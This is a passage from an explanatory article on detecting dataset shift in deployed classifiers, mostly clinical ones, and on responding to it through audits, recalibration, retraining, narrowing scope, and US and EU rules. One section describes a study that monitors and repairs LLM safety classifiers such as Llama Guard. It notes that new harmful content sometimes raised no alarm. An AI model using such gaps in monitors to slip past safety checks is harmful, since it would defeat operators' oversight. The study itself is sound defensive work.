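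Leong cautions that the study measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that gave every harmful prompt a high score would also have set off the alarm.

The false-alarm results are more directly useful. When Leong tested a monitor for DeBERTa on 3,768 harmless prompts from a more realistic mixture of sources, including conversations, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. Leong tested only one classifier this way, but the cause is likely to be common, since developers often calibrate monitors on tidier data than the classifier will receive.

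Suppose a hospital network tests four hospitals every week, or 208 times a year. A harmful shift is present in four of those tests, and the monitor detects 90% of these shifts. With a false-alarm rate of 23.4%, staff get about 48 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in 14 is real. At 2.6%, they get about five false alarms, and two alarms in five are real. The second estimate optimistically assumes that recalibration doesn't reduce detection. Staff should check some labels before they recalibrate, or they may add data from a real failure to the reference data.

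### From an alarm to a decision

Even after recalibration, three in five alarms in that example are false, so the network shouldn't withdraw the classifier on the strength of an alarm alone. Suppose the classifier is right for 90% of patients, a harmful shift would lower this to 60%, and the fallback is worth 0.75. Switching to the fallback gains 0.15 per case if the alarm is real and loses 0.15 if it is false. It is therefore worthwhile on average only if more than half of the alarms are real. A small labelled audit can settle most cases:

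1. Run a label-free test at each site, using reference data from that site.
2. After an alarm, check the recorded attributes and the gate's log. If out-of-scope cases are reaching the classifier, stop them first.
3. If the cases are in scope, label a random sample of recent ones from the affected site. A radiologist who hasn't seen the classifier's answers can often do this within days, even if the final diagnoses take a year.
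4. Compare the result with the site's minimum accuracy, using a rule fixed in advance.

Hospital C's accuracy was 0.90, and the minimum acceptable is 0.80. About 70 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.80 in a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the classifier is right in 63 of 70 cases, the approximate 95% interval is 0.83 to 0.97, and C can keep using it. If it is right in 46, the interval is 0.55 to 0.77, and C should send its cases to the fallback. If it is right in 54, the interval is 0.67 to 0.87, so C needs more labels and might have a doctor check every result in the meantime.

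The same labels can help explain a fall. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes first testing whether the label frequencies have changed and, if they haven't, testing for a change in the inputs and labels taken together. Seventy cases may be too few for this, especially if the disease is rare.

An audit that starts only after an alarm will never find the resistant strain, because the strain causes no alarm. Ginart and colleagues show that a policy of requesting labels only after an alarm has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever detector it uses. Their own policy always requests some labels and requests more when the inputs look unusual. On eight data streams, including emails, weather records and photographs of faces, it balanced labelling effort and monitoring errors better than either a fixed schedule or requesting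 labels only after an alarm.

The network should therefore keep labelling a few random cases at every hospital, even when there are no alarms. If a hospital can't supply labelled cases, the network should state when it last measured accuracy there and set an early date for removing the hospital from the scope unless someone retests the classifier there first.

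## Updating the model and changing the scope

Once a labelled audit has confirmed that a classifier is less accurate at a hospital, the hospital network can update the classifier and keep its scope, or narrow the scope so that the classifier is used on fewer cases.

### Five responses to an alarm

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) matches common causes of shift to possible remedies. Its supplement describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record-keeping software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A change to the inputs let the model work with both systems. Since the fault may be in the data feed, staff should check the inputs before they change the model. If the inputs are sound, the network has five options,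 from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate the probabilities | The model still ranks patients well, but its predicted risks are too high or too low |
| Move the cut-off | The model still ranks patients well, but it flags too many or too few |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients worse than before, and there are enough recent labels to learn from |
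| Narrow the scope | The failure is confined to one site, machine or group, and the fallback is better there |
| Withdraw the classifier | The failure is widespread, or nobody can tell where the classifier still works |

Recalibrating the model and moving its cut-off often have the same effect on which patients are flagged. Suppose the share of patients with a condition rises from 20% to 40%, and staff correct every predicted probability accordingly. A cut-off of 50% on the corrected probabilities then flags the same patients as a cut-off of about 27% on the old ones. Recalibration still matters when doctors read the probability itself. Neither change helps if the model ranks patients badly.

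Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it on recent data when a new treatment changes patients' outcomes. For a new disease or another unexpected event, they suggest that the model may need to be temporarily deactivated. These are sensible starting points, but knowing the cause of a shift isn't enough to tell how much harm it does. One of their examples is a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, which changes what a positive result means. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven Toronto hospitals. Two of them had switched to such a test in 2015, and the study's label-free monitor detected no shift there.

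Retraining also has risks. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn that a model retrained on a small recent sample may overfit and do no better than a recalibrated one. If doctors have been successfully treating the patients whom the model flags, retraining on the outcomes can make it underestimate the risk to such patients. But retraining can work when conditions change quickly. In a simulation by Subasri and colleagues, a model that predicts deaths in hospital performed significantly better during the COVID-19 pandemic when it was retrained each time their monitor raised an alarm.

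The network can narrow the scope before trying milder responses, because it can do so in an afternoon and reverse the decision later, while retraining and testing a model may take months. Suppose accuracy at Hospital C, which sees 20,000 patients a year, falls from 0.90 to 0.65, and the fallback is worth as much as an accuracy of 0.75. If a new model will take three months, sending C's 5,000 patients to the fallback in the meantime gains the equivalent of 500 correct decisions.

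### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model made by Epic Systems that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting that the model gave too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the problem to dataset shift. They say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

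*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. It compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

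Wong and colleagues are less sure of the cause. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that alone could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. The study did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

The committee therefore acted without knowing whether the model had become less accurate. That was reasonable, since doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves and the alerts were taking up their time during an emergency. Narrowing the scope to patients without COVID-19 would have required a quick and reliable way to tell who had it. Counting the patients with alerts might also have given earlier warning, because their share across the 24 hospitals had already reached 15% in the second week after the first case.

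### A repair loop for safety classifiers

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tests a complete sequence of alarm, audit, repair and acceptance test on safety classifiers that judge exchanges between a user and a language model. The repair leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a correction layer, which uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict breaks the operator's written policy. One small statistical model handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the layer reverses it.

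The loop works as follows:

1. A monitor raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more frequent than they were in the reference data.
2. The operator labels 300 recent exchanges and uses them to refit the correction layer.
3. The operator tests the refitted system on 300 other labelled exchanges. It passes if the share of unsafe exchanges it catches (its recall) is at most 5 percentage points below the level before the drift, and the share of safe exchanges it blocks is at most 5 points above.
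4. If it fails, the operator labels another 300 exchanges and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself, which means training it further on labelled examples.

Sandoval and Topcu ran the loop on Llama Guard 3. To simulate drift, they took ten categories of harmful content that the correction layer had not trained on and mixed each into recorded traffic at a gradually rising rate. They ran each category ten times, for a total of 100 episodes. The system met the earlier standard in 79 episodes, including 64 at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, and another language model produced them by applying the written policy.

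The accepted update caught a larger share of unsafe exchanges than the old correction layer in only 44 of the 79 episodes, so calling every accepted update a repair is an overstatement. In many of the other episodes, the old layer may already have been within the tolerance. With 300 test cases, the estimates of recall had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance alone could decide whether an update passed a 5-point tolerance. No episode used more than 1,500 labels, so the four attempts evidently shared one set of test cases, which gave a poor update several chances to pass. An operator could make the test stricter by also requiring evidence that the update performs better than the version in use.

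More labels helped only a little. When the researchers kept adding labels to each audit until they ran out of data, the number of successes rose to 87. The other 13 episodes still failed, even with up to 3,720 labels, perhaps because the classifier's internal state lacked the information that the correction layer needed.

The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on one such episode, which involved disinformation. This raised recall by an average of 6.3 points over five training runs, but four of the five resulting classifiers blocked too many safe exchanges. After the researchers also refitted the correction layer, all five met the standard on a large test set, and four passed a fresh test with 300 cases. These results support keeping fine-tuning as a last resort and testing its side effects, but they come from a single episode.

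The researchers also ran five sequences in which new categories appeared one after another. After each accepted repair, they added the new content to the reference data. The longest sequence had four repairs, and by then injected content made up more than half of the reference traffic. Two sequences ended when a new category raised no alarm. Without an alarm the operator collected no labels, so nobody could confirm that the new content was harmless.

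### New reference data, cut-offs and tests

A change of scope changes which cases are normal, so the network has to choose the new reference data deliberately. Suppose the Swiss screening programme stopped using its classifier on Philips images but left them in the reference data. Philips images tend to score lower, so scores would appear to rise, and a monitor might raise an alarm although nothing was wrong. The programme should also reconsider its cut-off, which the researchers had chosen for all three machines together.

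Widening the scope can make old alarm thresholds useless even if the model is as good as before. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. They tracked how many patients staff had to screen each month to find one true case, and the median during the first year was 19. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the median rose to 136. Among the original kind of patients it was only 22. An alarm based on the first year's figures would have gone off every month after the change, and retraining the model to fix the apparent decline would have been a mistake. The hospital had to decide whether screening 136 people per case was worthwhile.

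Some of this effect is arithmetic. If a classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, two thirds of its alerts are correct when 10% of patients have the disease, but only 15% are correct when 1% have it. For this reason, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a tool that detects collapsed lungs only on hospital inpatients, who have the condition more often. A hospital that later extended the tool to outpatients would need to choose a new cut-off or prepare staff for many more false alarms.

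Updates and new equipment can have the same effect without any change to the written scope. Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies, advise hospitals to repeat their local tests after any relevant change to the software or the equipment used with it. They cite a commercial breast-screening product whose update substantially changed the share of women it recalled, so users had to reset the cut-off. A network should store each model version with its scope statement, cut-offs, reference data and test results. Otherwise it may go back to an old model and run it with the new model's cut-off.

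### Widening the scope in stages

A classifier's accuracy at one site is a poor guide to its accuracy at the next. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a system for diagnosing cataracts that was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. The direction of the move can also matter. Subasri and colleagues found that models built at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models built at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

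Suppose the five-hospital network has retrained its model and wants to bring Hospital E back into scope. E sees about 250 patients a month. The network can proceed in four stages:

1. *Silent running.* The classifier scores E's cases in the background, and the fallback makes every decision. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this for new clinical settings. Staff can check that images arrive complete and that the share of patients flagged is plausible.
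2. *A labelled audit.* The network compares accuracy with its minimum of 0.80 and with the fallback's accuracy on the same cases. If the classifier's true accuracy at E is 0.88, about 136 labels give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the minimum. If the true accuracy is 0.84, this takes about 580 labels, or more than two months of E's patients.
3. *A limited release.* Doctors at one of E's clinics begin to use the results, while a human reader still checks every case. The network writes down in advance which result would end the release and who has the authority to end it.
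4. *Full use.* The network adds E to the scope statement, the gate and the reference data, and gives it its own alarm.

A limited release can reveal problems that running the model silently can't, because accuracy also depends on how staff use the output. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's model at one American health system. Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute the model's alerts. When the researchers simulated this, the c-statistic fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. In the simulation, early false alarms led to muting, which hid later alerts for patients who did develop sepsis.

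The network must be able to stop using the classifier at E if it needs to. If it reassigns the people who used to read E's scans, it can change the routing rule back in a minute but will have nobody to read the cases. It should keep enough readers available until the classifier has worked well at E for some time.

### When an update is worth its cost

Every update costs staff time, labels and some risk of making things worse. Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues (2024), in *AMUSE*, treat the timing of updates as a trade-off between accuracy and cost. Let ηₜ be the accuracy in period t of whichever model is in use. Let aₜ equal 1 if the developer retrains in that period and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the cost of an update on the same scale. The aim is to maximise

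$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\eta_t - \mu\,a_t\big).$$

Under this rule, an update is justified only if the accuracy regained, added up over the time the new model stays useful, exceeds μ. A statistically significant decline isn't enough by itself.

Suppose the four in-scope hospitals see about 8,080 patients a month, and an update must add 400 correct decisions to be worthwhile. If retraining adds one percentage point of accuracy, the network gains 81 correct decisions a month and reaches 400 in five months. If another change in practice cancels the gain after three months, the update was not worthwhile. If retraining adds four points but only at Hospital D, the network gains about 23 correct decisions a month and takes 17 months to reach 400.

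Nobody knows in advance how long the gain from an update will last, so Chislett and colleagues simulate many possible courses of drift, based on what the developer expects. A reinforcement-learning program is trained on these simulations to decide when to update, using the model's recent accuracy, its accuracy at the last update and the time since then. In tests on simulated data, the method performed about as well over the long run as existing methods and used fewer updates. It assumes that only the relation between inputs and labels changes. How well it works also depends on how closely the simulated drift resembles real drift, which would be hard for a hospital to judge in its first pandemic.

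The sum also doesn't protect the worst case, because accuracy at a small hospital could fall a long way and go uncorrected if fixing it cost more than it gained overall. A hospital network that has promised a minimum accuracy should first send cases to the fallback wherever accuracy is below that minimum, and then compare gains and costs to decide whether and when to retrain.

### Local or central maintenance

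A vendor can maintain one model for all its customers, or each hospital can adjust its own. Davis and colleagues think the better choice depends on the model's purpose. If health officials use a model to compare hospitals, someone should maintain it centrally, because local adjustments would hide the differences in care that the comparison is meant to find. If doctors use the predictions to treat patients, the probabilities should be right for the local population, which favours local maintenance.

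Practical limits often override that preference. Licences may forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a product, and small hospitals may lack the cases and analysts to do it well. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their monitoring and updating through regional organisations that already exchange health records. Brady and colleagues propose registries that compare one product's results across many hospitals. If a registry showed, for instance, that a product had failed on a single CT scanner after a software upgrade, the hospital could exclude that scanner and leave the model unchanged.

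Most networks would probably do best to share one model and give each site its own cut-offs, its own tests and the authority to stop using it. Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, needed very different cut-offs at different institutions to catch the same share of cases. Local teams also need advance notice of the vendor's updates, or they may mistake the effects of a new release for a change in their patients.

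### Rules in the United States

American law ties a medical device's authorisation to its *intended use*, which regulators infer from the manufacturer's labels, advertising and other evidence of its purpose. The more specific *indications for use* name the condition and the patients. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The FDA requires a new submission for a major change in the intended use or any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining a classifier.

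In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device has to stay within its intended use, so a plan is better suited to periodic retraining or support for another scanner than to extending the device to a different disease.

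These rules mainly apply to manufacturers. A hospital doesn't need the FDA's permission to stop using a classifier on one machine. Doctors are also generally allowed to use a legally sold device on their own patients outside its indications, though the manufacturer can't promote that use.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers scope, monitoring and change in more detail, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, set these dates. According to its preamble, late technical standards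 and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance harder than expected. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in application since 2021, already requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose and to monitor the device after sale.

Four parts of the AI Act bear directly on scope:

- *Intended purpose* is the use that the provider (usually the developer) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A scope statement therefore has legal weight if the provider puts it there.
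- *Deployers*, such as hospitals, must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It requires a new assessment.
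- *Post-market monitoring* is the provider's duty to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, according to a written plan. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that this duty survived the amendment, but that the European Commission will now publish guidance with a template for the plan, by 2 September 2027, instead of a binding template.

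A hospital that substantially modifies a product, for example by retraining it in a way that affects its compliance, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The amended text, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, which could help a hospital that wants to adapt a commercial classifier. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

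The details for medical devices may still change. The Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to say which. It cannot limit the duties of deployers or the requirements for post-market monitoring.

### Which changes need fresh approval

The table applies these rules to a classifier that counts as a medical device. The European column describes the position once the high-risk rules apply.

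| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital stops using the classifier at one site | No approval | No approval |
| A hospital adds a site within the intended use | No approval | No approval |
| A hospital moves the cut-off within the range that the instructions allow | No approval | No approval |
| The manufacturer retrains the model for the same use | New submission if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless an authorised plan covers it | New assessment if the change affects compliance and the provider had not planned for it |
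| The manufacturer adds a new group of patients | Usually a new submission, though a plan may cover some additions within the intended use | New assessment if this alters the intended purpose and the provider had not planned for it |
| The manufacturer adds a new disease | New submission | New assessment |
| A hospital uses the classifier on patients outside the intended use | Generally left to the doctor's judgement | Breaks the duty to follow the instructions; a hospital that modifies the system for this use may become its provider |

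Read literally, the European definition of a substantial modification also covers unplanned changes that narrow a product's intended purpose. A manufacturer that expects to drop a machine or a group of patients from that purpose after poor results should therefore describe that possibility in its first assessment.

A hospital can often widen its own use without asking any regulator. If Hospital E has an approved machine and the usual kinds of patients, it was probably within the product's intended use even when the classifier was right for only 68% of its patients. In that case, the network's own tests are the only safeguard against using a classifier that doesn't work for E's patients.
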